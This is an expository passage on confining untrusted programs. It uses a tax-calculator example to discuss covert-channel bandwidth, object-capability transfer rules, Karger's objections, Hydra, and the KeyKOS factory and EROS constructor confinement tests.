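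Auditing works only for events that are rare in ordinary use. Loepere thought that repeated requests for space on a full disk would stand out in a log, but page faults happen all the time. Gligor adds that an audit cannot show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the data first.

The more serious objection is that many secrets, like the customer's income, are short. Gligor admits that the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second do not follow from any specific policy. His example is a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough that the advice on auditing does not cover it, leaks the key in less than 11 minutes. He suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for such a system, so that the key expires before the last bit arrives.

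In Gligor's opposite case, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold, would take an hour to leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection. He considers this threat negligible. The right limit evidently depends on how large the secret is and how long it has to stay secret, and setting one limit for all systems takes neither into account.

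In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argue that capacity alone is not enough to judge a channel and propose an additional measure, the "small message criterion". *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained, high-rate leak would compromise. Capacity can also miss a channel that works once and then disappears, because, as Gligor notes, the usual calculations assume a channel can run indefinitely. A single burst averaged over unlimited time has a rate of zero, even if it contained the customer's whole tax return.

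Proctor and Neumann go further and reject slow channels for most installations. They argue that slowing a channel only denies malicious users the quick response that legitimate users enjoy. They calculate that even if a channel carries one signal every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of them wrong, the receiver can be 99% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question after about five hours. The question could be whether the customer earned more than $100,000, and the answer would still be useful the next day. They accept slow channels for data that soon goes out of date, such as some tactical military information. For everything else, they would give each security level its own processors and share only carefully designed disk drives and network units.

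### Noise, delays and one-way relays

Designers who cannot afford separate processors can still slow a channel. Unix gives each process an identifying number, and on most systems each new process gets the next number in sequence. The vendor's program can start two processes and compare their numbers. If the numbers are not consecutive, another program started a process in between, so the calculator can send bits by starting a process or not. Gligor puts this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. If the kernel picks unused numbers at random instead, the rate can fall to almost nothing, with negligible effect on performance.

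Running extra programs that disturb the channel at random is less attractive. They can remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but they slow down everyone else. With a 75% reduction, the 47-bit-per-second channel on Secure Xenix would still carry about 12 bits per second, and leaking the 1,000-bit record would take only 84 seconds instead of 21.

Delays slow ordinary programs less if the kernel applies them only to rare events. When a program tries to open a file and the shared table is full, the kernel can make it wait before reporting the error. Ordinary programs rarely find the table full, so they rarely wait. But a simple estimate can overstate how much the delay slows the channel. Suppose one signal takes 0.02 seconds and the other, after the delay, takes 1.02. If the calculator used both equally often, it would send about 1.9 bits per second, but it can send more with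 a code that mostly uses the quick signal. Gligor prefers a method by Jonathan Millen that allows for such codes by counting the number N(t) of different messages that fit into a time t. The capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t) / t as t grows, which here is about 4.1 bits per second.

Noise also offers a version of Lipner's virtual clock with less overhead. "Fuzzy time" randomizes the relation between the time a program sees and real time, so the vendor's program can no longer measure short delays accurately. Gligor reports that this slowed a VAX system by only 5–6%. Wray's model of timing channels provided a justification for the countermeasures used in the same family of systems.

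The NRL Pump, a relay developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, passes messages from a less secret machine to a more secret one and adds random delays to the link between them. The vendor might use such a relay to send new tax tables to the customer's machine, and would need an acknowledgement to know that each table had arrived. A malicious program on the customer's machine could send data back by acknowledging some tables quickly and others slowly. A relay with no return path would stop this, but the vendor would never know if a table went missing.

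The Pump stores each message in its own buffer and sends the acknowledgement itself after a random delay. The average delay follows the recent speed of the receiving machine, because the buffer would overflow if the vendor kept sending faster than the customer's machine could read. A program that reads slowly for long enough can therefore still slow the acknowledgements the vendor receives. But a single acknowledgement now reveals very little, so the program has to keep a steady pace over many messages to send one bit.

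## How capabilities bound what a program can reach

Delays, noise and relays deal with covert channels, but they achieve little if the tax calculator can write the income records to a file that the vendor can read. An overt leak like this requires a capability, so the customer needs to know which capabilities the calculator has when it starts and which it could obtain later.

### How a program obtains a capability

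In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) sets out the rules for what he calls object-capability systems. In such a system, files and running programs are objects, and one object can affect another only by sending it a message, which requires a capability for the receiver. A message can contain data and copies of other capabilities, and the system keeps data and capabilities separate. For example, the seL4 kernel keeps capabilities in kernel memory that no program can map, according to *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026).

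Under Miller's rules, the calculator can come to hold a capability for an object in four ways:

- Initial conditions: the calculator already holds the capability when the analysis begins.
- Parenthood: the calculator creates the object, and at that moment holds the only capability for it.
- Endowment: a program that holds a capability for the object creates the calculator and gives it a copy from the start.
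- Introduction: a program that holds capabilities for both the calculator and the object sends the calculator a copy of the one for the object.

Under the introduction rule, a program that holds a capability for the vendor's mailbox can pass it only to a recipient for which it also holds a capability. This is because a program can send messages only through capabilities it holds.

### Why separate groups stay separate

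Objects and capabilities form a graph in which each object is a dot and each capability is an arrow from its holder to the object it names. Two objects belong to the same group if a chain of arrows joins them. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter because a caller can create a reply object and send a capability for it with a request, which lets the receiver answer.

If no chain joins two groups at the start, none ever will. The proof is by induction over the steps that programs take. Suppose the groups are still separate after some number of steps. The next step can change the arrows in only three ways:

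1. A program drops a capability. This removes an arrow, so it cannot join anything.
2. A program creates an object. The new object has arrows only to things its creator could give it, and only its creator has an arrow to it. It therefore joins its creator's group.
3. A program sends a capability to another program. The sender already had arrows to both the receiver and the object, so all three were in one group, and the new arrow stays inside it.

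The groups therefore stay separate after the next step, and so after every step. Miller and Shapiro summarize the result as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The same argument applies to data, since overt messages also travel only along arrows.

An example system has five objects: the customer's program, the income records, the tax calculator, the vendor's program, and a mailbox file that the vendor's program reads. The customer's program holds capabilities for the records and the calculator. The vendor's program holds one for the mailbox. The other three objects hold none.

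| Transfer | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's program gives the calculator the income records | Yes | It holds capabilities for both |
| The customer's program gives the calculator the mailbox | No | It has no capability for the mailbox |
| The vendor's program gives the calculator the mailbox | No | It has no capability for the calculator |
| The calculator gives the vendor's program the income records | No | It has no capability for the vendor's program |

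After the one transfer that is possible, the calculator can read the records, but there is still no chain from it to the vendor.

If the vendor's program had kept a capability for the calculator, it could send the calculator a capability for the mailbox, and the calculator could copy the records into the mailbox. A customer who had checked only which capabilities the calculator holds would miss this risk, so the customer also has to know who holds capabilities for the calculator.

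If the extra arrow instead runs from the customer's program to the vendor's program, perhaps for paying the bill, the two groups again become one. But now only the customer's program can introduce the calculator to the vendor, so a leak depends on what the customer's program does. Miller says that analyzing the graph can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe", and here it gives a "maybe". To get a "no", somebody has to examine the code of the program that bridges the two groups. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) makes a related point about processors with built-in capabilities. A rule that reachable authority never grows is not enough when a capability can stand for a program, because the authority it conveys depends on that program's code.

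### The case against capabilities

For decades, many security researchers believed that capability systems could not confine programs. In *Improving Security and Performance for Capability Systems*, Karger (1988) wrote of these systems' "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". He argued that programs can pass capabilities to each other as arguments or leave them in shared storage, and that any program holding a capability can use it. With access control lists, designers can easily add a security label check where the system consults the list, but a traditional capability system has no equivalent step where they could add one.

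Karger's example is a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function. Suppose the calculator arrives with a stored capability for writing to a public file, or gets one from an object that everyone can read. Nobody broke a rule by leaving the capability there, since the file is public. When the customer gives the calculator private income records, it copies them into the public file, and the vendor reads them.

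### What Hydra tried

Hydra, a capability system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, had a defence against programs that leak their users' data. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* explains it with the example of a tax program. A user named Nelson passes in an object containing his income data and expects the program to put a completed tax form in the same object. He fears that the program will also send information to a spy, perhaps a single bit showing whether he has controlling interests in more than ten major banks.

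Each Hydra capability includes a list of rights, one of which is the right to store the capability in another object. If Nelson removes this right before passing a capability to the tax program, the program can use the capability but cannot leave a copy of it where the spy might find it. This answers the complaint that holders can pass capabilities on freely, but it doesn't confine the data. The program can still create a new object, copy the income figures into it and share that object instead.

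The other is the right to modify, which a program needs to change an object. Nelson can call the tax program through a capability that lacks this right. Hydra then removes the right from every capability the program brings with it, but not from those Nelson passes in. The program can read its own tax tables and fill in Nelson's form, but it cannot write to anything it shares with the spy.

If the program fetches a second capability through one that lacks the right to modify, the second loses that right as well. The program's own capabilities therefore become transitively read-only, so it can change nothing through them or through other capabilities it fetches with them. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, which also holds here, any other program it brought along runs confined, but Nelson can vouch for an unconfined one by passing in a capability for it. Cohen and Jefferson leave covert channels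 open, and a variable bill can still carry data.

Karger's Trojan horse would fail on Hydra because the stored capability would no longer allow writing. But Karger objected that Hydra stops a confined program from writing to any object it brought with it, even when the object has the same security label as the customer's data and writing to it would be harmless. An editor that keeps backup copies in its own file would stop working. Because formal verification was so difficult, Karger expected most software to be untrusted and therefore to need confinement. He concluded that Hydra's solution was unworkable.

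Karger made a similar complaint about PSOS, a design that nobody had built. PSOS would stop programs from storing write capabilities in protected documents, and Karger thought this would break honest programs that needed to do so. His own design, SCAP, makes a capability necessary but not sufficient for access. Before a program can use one, the kernel compares the labels of the program and the object. A calculator running on private data could keep its capability for a public file but use it only to read the file.

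These objections are about the burden of confinement, and they don't show that it is impossible. Programmers could rewrite the editor to accept a backup file from its caller, though that is a lot of work if every program needs it. Later in the same chapter, Karger concedes that KeyKOS achieves confinement with its factories, which check what a new program holds. He says that this appears to reduce performance significantly, but his evidence is weak. He compares a KeyKOS figure of "about 200 instruction cycles" per call with roughly 57 instructions on the Cambridge CAP computer, but he is unsure what the KeyKOS figure measures and calls the comparison "highly suspect".

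### Which objections the connection rule answers

Miller, Yee and Shapiro gave the most direct reply in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They think the common comparison of capabilities to keys misled the critics. Anyone with a key can copy it for anyone else, and if capabilities worked like that, the critics would be right. In an object-capability system, however, a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach. A customer who doesn't want the calculator to give the vendor anything can leave the two unconnected, so confinement depends on the connections that exist at the start.

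If the system enforces the introduction rule, this answers the claim that capabilities spread without limit. Miller writes that capabilities without the rule cannot solve the confinement problem, and that Lampson's description of capabilities in *Protection* left it out, which may help explain why so many people overlooked it. He also writes that Cal-TSS, an early capability system, lacked the rule, although three years earlier he and his coauthors had listed Cal-TSS among the systems that had it.

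Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten, whom Miller and colleagues quote, raised the more careful objection that two programs can share capabilities without the system's involvement if they can send each other object references. This is true, but the customer can prevent the two programs from communicating. That doesn't help if the calculator needs to communicate with the vendor. Shared capabilities are then the smaller worry, though, since the calculator could put the income records directly in a message.

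Boebert's 1984 objection concerned the *-property, the rule against writing to a lower label. Suppose a public program has a capability to write to a public file and stores the capability in that file. The calculator, running as private, may read public files, so it can retrieve the capability and use it to write the income records into the file.

The connection rule alone doesn't resolve this, because the two programs share a file and so belong to the same group. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations, so the customer can let the calculator read the file's data but not any capabilities stored in it. Miller and Shapiro build a similar one-way channel from two small functions that share a variable. One function only stores an integer and the other only returns it, so the code rules out a transfer of capabilities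 that the graph alone leaves possible.

Boebert's attack works where a capability is just a secret string of bits, like a password, because any channel for data can then carry it. Karger describes a system from Monash University that defends against the attack. Its operating system combines every password that grants write access with a secret number belonging to the process that uses it, so a password that a confined process picks up from an outsider doesn't work.

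Karger's Trojan horse is the hardest case for the reply. The rules limit what the calculator can obtain later, but the Trojan horse may have had its capability from the beginning. The customer therefore needs a way to ensure the calculator starts with no hidden connections.

### The sealed calculator

Miller and Shapiro solve this with a software version of their boxed calculator, the one with no wires coming out. The vendor supplies only code and the customer supplies every capability:

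1. The vendor gives the code to a factory maker, a small program that both parties trust. The factory maker accepts only data, so the vendor cannot include a capability.
2. The factory maker returns a factory, which contains the code and no capabilities. It stamps the factory with a trademark that no other program can apply.
3. The vendor sends the factory to the customer, whose program checks the trademark and rejects anything without it.
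4. The customer asks the factory for a new calculator and supplies its capabilities, perhaps one for reading the income records and one for writing the return. A loader, the part of the system that starts new programs, combines them with the code and gives the customer the only capability for the result.

We can now use the rules of transfer to work out what the calculator can reach. It did not exist before step 4, so it has no earlier connections. The customer supplied its entire endowment. Nobody else holds a capability for it, so only the customer, or an object that the customer has connected it to, can introduce it to anything. Anything the calculator creates starts with no more than the calculator can give it. If the customer makes two calculators from the same factory, they can't communicate with each other unless the customer connects them.

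The trademark proves that the factory came from the factory maker and so contains only code. It doesn't rule out malicious code or arithmetic errors. The customer can run the code but cannot read or change it, so the arrangement also suits Lampson's mutually suspicious buyer and seller, provided they trust the same factory maker and the system it runs on.

For this to work, the loader must ensure that a name in the code, such as the name of the vendor's mailbox, is useless unless the customer has supplied a capability to go with it. Miller uses the term "magic name" for a name that the system itself connects to some authority. Java breaks this rule because the names of certain system classes give a program authority that the person loading it cannot withhold. Unix breaks it too, since a new program can use system calls to reach things that its caller never passed to it.

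Researchers have since proved theorems of this kind for capability machines, processors that enforce capabilities in hardware. The 2023 work on universal contracts shows that arbitrary code that starts with safe values cannot exceed the authority of those values. *Cerisier* (2026) similarly proves that the machine executes safely if every register holds a value that is safe to share. In both cases, whoever starts the untrusted code has to establish that the values they give it are safe, much as the customer does in step 4.

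### Programs that are already running

Miller and Shapiro call the new calculator a controlled subject, because the customer knows that it started in an environment the customer controlled. A calculator that is already running when the vendor offers it is an uncontrolled subject. The customer receives a capability for sending it messages, but cannot see who else can reach it or which capabilities it holds, which may include one for the vendor's mailbox.

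The customer has no right to remove that connection. The customer can instead pass the calculator a capability for a forwarder, a small object that relays requests to the income records, and later turn the forwarder off. This ends the calculator's access but doesn't recover anything it has already copied.

The same difficulty arises when the calculator runs on somebody else's machine, like a remote tool server for an AI agent. Miller points out that a network carries only messages, so the customer cannot observe how a program at the other end was created or what it is connected to. The vendor can claim that a trustworthy loader started it, and the customer must decide whether to believe that. A vendor with secret code, like the firm behind WebTax, worries instead about running it on the customer's machine. Miller concludes that if there is no machine both are willing to rely on, they cannot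 arrange for the customer to use the calculator.

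## The KeyKOS factory

KeyKOS was a commercial operating system that let a customer check, before running an untrusted program, which capabilities it would start with. Its designers called the mechanism a factory. It is about two decades older than Miller and Shapiro's factory, which produced the sealed calculator above. Theirs accepts only code, while the KeyKOS factory also lets the vendor include capabilities, such as one for reading tax tables that change every year. The KeyKOS factory keeps a list of the capabilities that could carry data out, and the customer can have that list checked.

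Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, began work on KeyKOS in 1975. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues write in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that one requirement was to serve mutually suspicious customers on the same machine at the same time. The system went into production in January 1983, and Norman Hardy, one of its designers, received US patent 4,584,639 for the design in April 1986. In the patent, *Computer security system*, Hardy (1986) argues that capabilities alone cannot protect both a customer's data and a vendor's program. Either the customer gives the vendor's program a capability for the data, or the vendor gives the customer a capability for the program, and one of them can then steal from the other.

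### Pages, nodes and domains

The designers called capabilities keys. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, in *Security in KeyKOS*, a paper from 1986, describe the objects that keys refer to. The factory uses five kinds:

- A page holds 4,096 bytes of data or code, and cannot hold keys.
- A node has 16 slots, each of which holds one key, and cannot hold data or code.
- A domain is roughly a process. It consists of three nodes, one of which holds the keys its program can use. The program refers to a key by its slot number and never handles the key itself, much as a Unix process uses a file descriptor.
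- A space bank supplies pages and nodes.
- A meter supplies processor time.

Several kinds of key can refer to a domain, but two matter most here. An entry key lets its holder send the domain a message, which can contain data and up to four keys. A domain key is much stronger, because its holder can read and change everything in the domain, including the keys stored there. The customer will receive only an entry key to the tax calculator.

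*KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes how space banks work. A new page is filled with zeros, and only the bank and the requester hold keys to it. The holder of a bank can create a smaller one with its own limit. A customer can therefore create a small bank for the calculator and later order that bank to take back everything it supplied. Every key to those pages and nodes then becomes a null key, which gives no authority.

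### Why a fetch key is too strong

Suppose the vendor keeps its tax tables in a two-level tree. For each tax year, the top node holds a key to a lower node, which holds keys to the pages with that year's tables. The vendor has to update the tables, so all these keys allow changes. The calculator only needs to read the tables.

KeyKOS has a fetch key, which lets its holder copy keys out of a node but not put any in. If the calculator has a fetch key to the top node, it cannot change that node. But it can fetch the key to a lower node, and the fetched key keeps all its authority. With it, the calculator can get a key for writing to one of the pages and write the customer's income there. The vendor can read that page, so a fetch key can allow a leak even though it looks read-only.

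A sense key closes this path by weakening every key that a program fetches through it:

| Key stored in the node | What a fetch key returns | What a sense key returns |
|---|---|---|
| Key for reading and changing a lower node | The same key | A sense key to the lower node |
| Key for reading and writing a page | The same key | A read-only key to the page |
| Entry key to one of the vendor's programs | The same key | A null key |
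| A number | The number | The number |

When the calculator reaches a lower node through a sense key, it gets another sense key, so the protection holds at any depth in the tree. The sense key is therefore a transitively read-only capability, which KeyKOS calls sensory. Hardy wrote in 1985 that, as far as the designers knew, no earlier capability system had a read-only key to a whole structure. Hydra's rule about the right to modify came close, though.

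The owner of a segment, a larger region of memory, can attach a handler program called a keeper. When a program reads an address with no page behind it, the kernel calls the keeper and passes it the address. If the vendor had supplied the keeper, the calculator could leak ten bits by choosing which of 1,024 missing addresses to read. KeyKOS prevents this leak by ensuring that a segment key fetched through a sense key cannot trigger a call to the keeper.

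### Building and sealing

The vendor begins by calling the factory creator, a trusted program that comes with KeyKOS. The vendor supplies a space bank and a meter, and receives an empty factory and a builder's key for filling it.

The factory has places for 19 keys. One is for the calculator's code, 16 are for whatever else the calculator needs, and the other two are for a program that handles its errors. The vendor has to install each key in one of three ways:

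- As a sensory key, such as a read-only key to the code or a sense key to the tax tables. The factory checks the key's type with the kernel and refuses it if it is not sensory.
- As a requestor's key, which is a key for using another factory. The factory checks that the other program really is a factory.
- As a hole, which may be any key. The factory adds it to its list of holes.

The calculator also needs to write to its own variables, but a key for writing to the vendor's copy of the program would break confinement. KeyKOS therefore provides a memory manager that lets the calculator read the vendor's pages. When the calculator first writes to a page, the manager allocates a new page from the customer's bank, copies the old contents into it, and replaces the vendor's page with it.

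The vendor then seals the factory and receives a requestor's key that it can give to customers. After sealing, the vendor cannot install more holes or nested factories. In the main design in Hardy's patent, it can still replace sensory keys, so it can issue next year's tables or even new code. The customer's check therefore does not guarantee that the code will stay the same, but any new code will have no additional way to send data out.

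### Checking the holes

In KeyKOS, the customer lists acceptable holes in a second factory, called the reference factory. It has no holes if the customer will accept none, but if the customer trusts a particular printing service, for example, it includes a key to that service as a hole. The customer can build the reference factory or use an existing one.

The patent calls the checking mechanism a hole comparator. The customer sends the vendor's requestor's key to the reference factory, and the comparison takes four steps:

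1. The reference factory passes the vendor's key to the trusted program that creates the domain for every factory. This program recognizes its own products by a mark that only it can apply. If the vendor has written a program that merely imitates a factory, the comparison stops here and returns 2.
2. If the factory is genuine, the trusted program returns a domain key to it. The reference factory uses this key to find the small domain that keeps the vendor's list of holes.
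3. The reference factory's own list-keeping domain checks that the vendor's is also genuine, and then reads its list.
4. It looks for each of the vendor's holes in its own list. If it finds them all, the comparison returns 0. If even one is missing, it returns 1.

The customer receives only the return code, so they cannot tell from a result of 1 which hole caused the problem. To accept that hole, the customer would have to get a key to the same object and put that key in a reference factory.

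Rajunas and colleagues call what this test measures "discretion". A program's discretion depends on the set of holes it may have, and a program with fewer holes is more discreet. They add that anything a factory's products create has no additional holes. They also describe such products as free of Trojan horses, but this needs qualifying because the check covers only keys. A calculator with perfect discretion can still contain malicious code or get the tax wrong, but the code has no overt channel for sending the income records to the vendor.

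### Factories inside factories

The tax calculator might need a program that converts foreign income into dollars. Suppose another company supplies the converter in a separate factory, and the vendor installs a requestor's key to that factory. Each calculator can then create its own private converter.

Any hole in the converter is effectively a hole in the calculator, because the calculator could pass the income records to the converter to send out. So when the vendor installs the converter's requestor's key in the calculator's factory, the factory copies the converter's list of holes into its own. If the converter has a key to a company that publishes exchange rates, that key then appears on the calculator's list too.

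The customer has to check only one list, however deeply the factories are nested. If the converter's factory contains a third factory, the converter's list includes the third factory's holes. The list stays complete because a factory issues a requestor's key only after its builder has sealed it. This order also prevents factories from containing each other in a circle, since each would have to be sealed before the next.

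The vendor may instead install the requestor's key to the converter as a hole. This makes sense if customers trust the converter but not everything it is connected to, as they might with a standard utility supplied with the system. The customer then accepts one key to the utility instead of judging each of its holes. The two ways of installing a factory match the two cases in Lampson's transitivity rule. The system confines a nested factory's program along with its caller, and the customer trusts a factory installed as a hole.

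### A clean factory and a hidden key

Suppose the vendor prepares two versions of the calculator. The second also has a key to the vendor's own space bank, the example Rajunas and colleagues use. The customer's reference factory has no holes.

| Key in the factory | How the vendor installs it | What goes on the list of holes | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculator's code, read-only | Sensory key | Nothing | Both |
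| The tax tables, through a sense key | Sensory key | Nothing | Both |
| The currency converter, which has no holes | Requestor's key | Nothing | Both |
| The vendor's space bank | Hole | The key to the bank | Second only |

The comparison for the clean version returns 0. The customer then asks the vendor's factory for a calculator, supplying a space bank and a meter. The customer can also supply one "wild card" key, such as a key to a printer, if the program needs it. The factory gets nodes from the customer's bank, builds a new domain and starts the vendor's code in it. The code sets up its working storage, also from the customer's bank, and returns an entry key to the customer.

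The customer can now send the calculator a read-only key to the income records. The calculator has the keys the factory vetted, those the customer supplied, and a few for managing its own domain. None of these gives it an overt way to reach the vendor. Its processor time is charged to the customer's meter, so the calculator also cannot send the vendor data hidden in a bill for running time.

The second version would store a copy of the records in pages from the vendor's space bank. KeyKOS lets users write their own space banks, and the vendor's could keep a key to every page it supplied, which would let the vendor read the copy. But the bank's key is on the vendor's list and not on the customer's, so the comparison returns 1. The customer rejects the factory before giving it any data.

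The vendor could try to keep the bank's key off the list:

- If it tries to install the key as sensory, the factory refuses, because a key to a space bank is an entry key and an entry key can carry a message.
- If it puts the key in a node and installs a sense key to that node, the calculator will get a null key when it fetches the bank's key.
- If it puts the key in the converter's factory, that factory lists it as a hole and the calculator's factory copies the entry.
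- If it waits until after sealing, the factory no longer accepts holes.

This also addresses Karger's Trojan horse, because that program's stored key to a public file would count as a hole regardless of the file's label. Rajunas and colleagues saw no need for security labels inside KeyKOS, because security there depends on which objects a program is connected to.

Some holes have legitimate purposes. A vendor that charges for each return might want the calculator to report every run to a billing program. The calculator would need an entry key to that program, and that key is a hole. The factory makes the vendor disclose this channel but does not limit what the calculator sends through it, so a customer who accepts the hole has to trust the billing program with whatever it receives.

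In the patent's main design, a hole stays on the list even if the vendor later replaces the key with a sensory one. Hardy also describes a version in which the list drops a hole once no other part of the factory contains it. A vendor could then remove a hole when a customer complained about it.

### Protecting the vendor's code

The customer owns the storage that the calculator runs in, but cannot use that ownership to read the program. An entry key gives no access to a domain's code or memory. Hardy's 1985 paper adds that on a computer with two instruction sets, the key's holder could not even tell which one the domain was using.

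A customer who supplied a fake space bank could keep keys to all the storage the calculator obtained from it and use them to read the vendor's code. The factory therefore accepts only an official bank, which KeyKOS provides and which never supplies the same page twice. The customer can still order the bank to take the storage back, which destroys the calculator without revealing its contents.

The vendor, in turn, cannot look inside a customer's calculator. If the calculator crashes, the vendor may need to find the fault. The vendor can get a key to the trusted program that created the calculator's domain, and this program can turn an entry key into a domain key. But the vendor doesn't have an entry key, so the customer has to agree to provide one. The customer should remove the income records first, because a domain key gives access to everything in the domain.

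### Programs that remember

Rajunas and colleagues write that KeyKOS does not need Lampson's requirement that confined programs be memoryless. Each customer gets a separate calculator, and the vendor has no key with which to call it later. The calculator can therefore keep last year's tax return and use it this year.

KeyKOS makes this kind of memory easy to use. A domain lasts until someone deletes it, and the system saves the state of every domain to disk every few minutes, so the calculator survives a power failure. The customer has to be careful about sharing the entry key, because anyone who receives it can call the same calculator, which may still have the customer's records. Another user should get a new calculator from the factory.

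### Trusted code and the cost of a call

The customer has to trust the kernel and the programs that build and check factories. Rajunas and colleagues put the security-critical code at 25,000 lines of assembler in the kernel and another 25,000 lines in domains. The domain code includes the official space bank, the factory creator and the program that authenticates users. Key Logic, which took over KeyKOS in 1985, later rewrote the kernel. Bomberger and colleagues put the new version at about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 of assembler.

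Hardy's patent has a shorter list of trusted domains, which includes only the programs that create factories, domain creators and the domains that list holes, on the grounds that customers can use these and the kernel to test everything else. The longer list seems safer, because if the official bank supplied the same page to the calculator and the vendor, the factory's check would not detect this, and the vendor could read whatever the calculator wrote there.

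Hardy believed that the security of the basic architecture could be proved. The patent explains the reasoning behind the factory in detail but contains no such proof. Researchers later proved the corresponding test correct for EROS, a successor to KeyKOS.

Rajunas and colleagues reported that a call from one domain to another took about 200 instructions on an IBM 370, or a fifth of a millisecond at a million instructions per second. They thought this reasonable because the call changes the running code, its memory and all its access rights. Bomberger and colleagues later reported that passing a message between domains took 90 instructions on the same family of computers.

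These figures weaken Karger's suggestion that factories made KeyKOS slow. Any call between domains takes the 200 instructions, whether or not the program came from a factory. The hole comparison takes extra work, but the customer needs it only before creating the calculator, so it doesn't slow later calls. A program split into many small domains would still spend many instructions on calls between them.

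### Page residency, busy services and the clock

Rajunas and colleagues say that KeyKOS has no conventional storage channels, such as shared files and variables, because domains share nothing unless someone arranges it, but they concede that it has several timing channels.

The first is the channel that Mullen had demonstrated on Multics about ten years earlier, which depends on whether a shared page is already in memory. On KeyKOS, the calculator and the vendor's program could use the pages of the tax tables. Rajunas and colleagues thought it hard to determine whether a program could tell the delay of fetching a page from the effects of scheduling, but agreed that the leak was possible in theory. Mullen's success suggests that they could have made a stronger claim.

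A similar signal comes from calling a domain that may or may not be in memory and ready to run. A caller also has to wait if a shared service is busy. Even a calculator with no holes shares a service with the vendor. In the patent's design, each new calculator gets a key to the trusted program that created its domain, and the vendor can get a key to the same program. The calculator could affect how long the vendor's calls take by calling that program repeatedly or leaving it alone.

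Rajunas and colleagues point out that the activity of other domains tends to obscure these signals, but this would only slow the leak.

The space banks help with some other channels. A program cannot see how much storage remains on the whole system, which should prevent the full-disk leak as long as the banks have not committed more storage than exists. In a mailing-list thread begun by Schnabel (2019), *Questions about KeyKOS*, KeyKOS developer Bill Frantz recalled that the system could also keep different users' storage on separate disk drives, which reduced some covert channels. For example, separate drives would prevent programs from signaling through the position of a shared disk arm.

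Rajunas and colleagues considered the system clock the source of the most promising covert channels and wrote that a virtual clock could close them all. The vendor's program would then measure the same elapsed time whether a page was in memory or on disk. IBM had built this change into an experimental machine but did not sell it.

A virtual clock would have the same limitation as Lipner's, since the vendor could still use a watch. It might also leave some signals that need no clock. Rajunas and colleagues mention a few obscure cases in which a program does not run the same way every time, some involving interruptible instructions and another involving an undocumented instruction. A program could detect such events through their effect on its own execution.

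## The EROS constructor and the proof of its confinement test

EROS was a research operating system that Heiser (2002) describes in lecture notes as a redesign of KeyKOS. It kept the KeyKOS factory, renamed the constructor, and reduced the factory's report on holes to a yes or no. Jonathan Shapiro, who designed EROS, worked with Samuel Weber on a proof that the test behind this answer is correct. According to Shapiro's *Retrospective on the EROS Secure Operating System* (2004), the work took place at the University of Pennsylvania, IBM, the EROS Group and Johns Hopkins University, and the system ran on mass-market hardware.

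### The metaconstructor

In October 2005, Shapiro explained the design in a series of messages to a mailing list. In the main one, *The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005), the vendor of a program prepares it for customers in four steps:

1. The vendor's linker, the tool that assembles compiled code into a program, builds an image of the program in memory.
2. The linker asks the metaconstructor for a new, empty constructor. The metaconstructor is a trusted program that is available to everyone. The linker gives it a space bank and a schedule capability, which supplies processor time as a meter does in KeyKOS.
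3. The linker installs capabilities in the constructor one at a time. With each one, it specifies where in a new process the capability should go.
4. The linker seals the constructor. Nobody can add capabilities after that, and the constructor will now make copies of the program.

A customer gets a tax calculator from the sealed constructor by supplying a space bank and a schedule capability, much as with a KeyKOS factory. Shapiro says starting a program this way is significantly faster than using `fork` and `exec`, the usual method on Unix.

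Before doing any of this, the customer can ask the constructor whether a new calculator would have any capability to the outside world besides those the customer provides. If the answer is no, the calculator will be confined.

As in KeyKOS, the vendor might supply an imitation constructor, so the customer also checks with the metaconstructor that the constructor is genuine. Each process in EROS carries a capability called a brand, and only constructors can have the kernel check whether a process's brand matches one they hold. The metaconstructor is a constructor that creates other constructors, so it can use this check to identify them.

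The customer also needs a genuine metaconstructor. The software that creates user accounts gives each account a capability to it, and the chain of trust ends there. Shapiro concedes that an attacker could break the chain by getting a customer's programs to use a fake metaconstructor together with a fake constructor. He thinks this would be hard unless the shell were badly designed. If users are inexperienced, he suggests letting only the system's installer create constructors.

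Bas Wijnen, another participant in the discussion, had assumed that confined programs would not need a constructor, since a constructor's purpose was to hand out external capabilities. Shapiro replied that constructors make all EROS processes, and that each process needs at least one external capability, for the memory containing its code. The customer therefore has to ask what kind of external capabilities the calculator will have.

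### Weak capabilities

EROS shared a problem with KeyKOS, because a program with read-only access to a node could still fetch read-write capabilities from it. In the lecture slides *Thinking About Capabilities*, Shapiro (2004) compares this to a constant object in a programming language that contains a pointer to something that isn't constant.

The EROS counterpart of the sense key is an access restriction called "weak", which makes a capability transitively read-only. Any capability that a program fetches through a weak capability is itself read-only and weak, whatever rights the stored original has.

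The kernel can apply this rule to pages and nodes because it implements them and the operations that change them. It cannot apply the rule to a service that runs as an ordinary program. Other programs send messages to such a service through an endpoint capability, and the kernel cannot determine whether the service will store what it receives. Marcus Brinkmann asked on the mailing list whether a program could escape confinement through a new type of object whose "read-only" operations secretly stored data. Shapiro answered that an endpoint capability fetched through a weak capability becomes a void capability, which gives no authority.

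In principle, the kernel could make exceptions for services known to be trustworthy. Shapiro rejected this because people would quickly abuse it and no security evaluation would pass a system that allowed it. Exceptions would also break a rule EROS inherited from KeyKOS, that the kernel never relies on outside code, even the space bank, for its own correctness. EROS later relaxed the rule for device drivers, but its designers treat most drivers as part of the kernel when deciding what to trust.

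### The confinement test

The constructor can run the test on each capability as the vendor installs it:

1. If the capability is transitively read-only, it is safe. Only capabilities for objects that the kernel implements can qualify.
2. If the capability is for another genuine, sealed constructor whose own products are confined, it is also safe.
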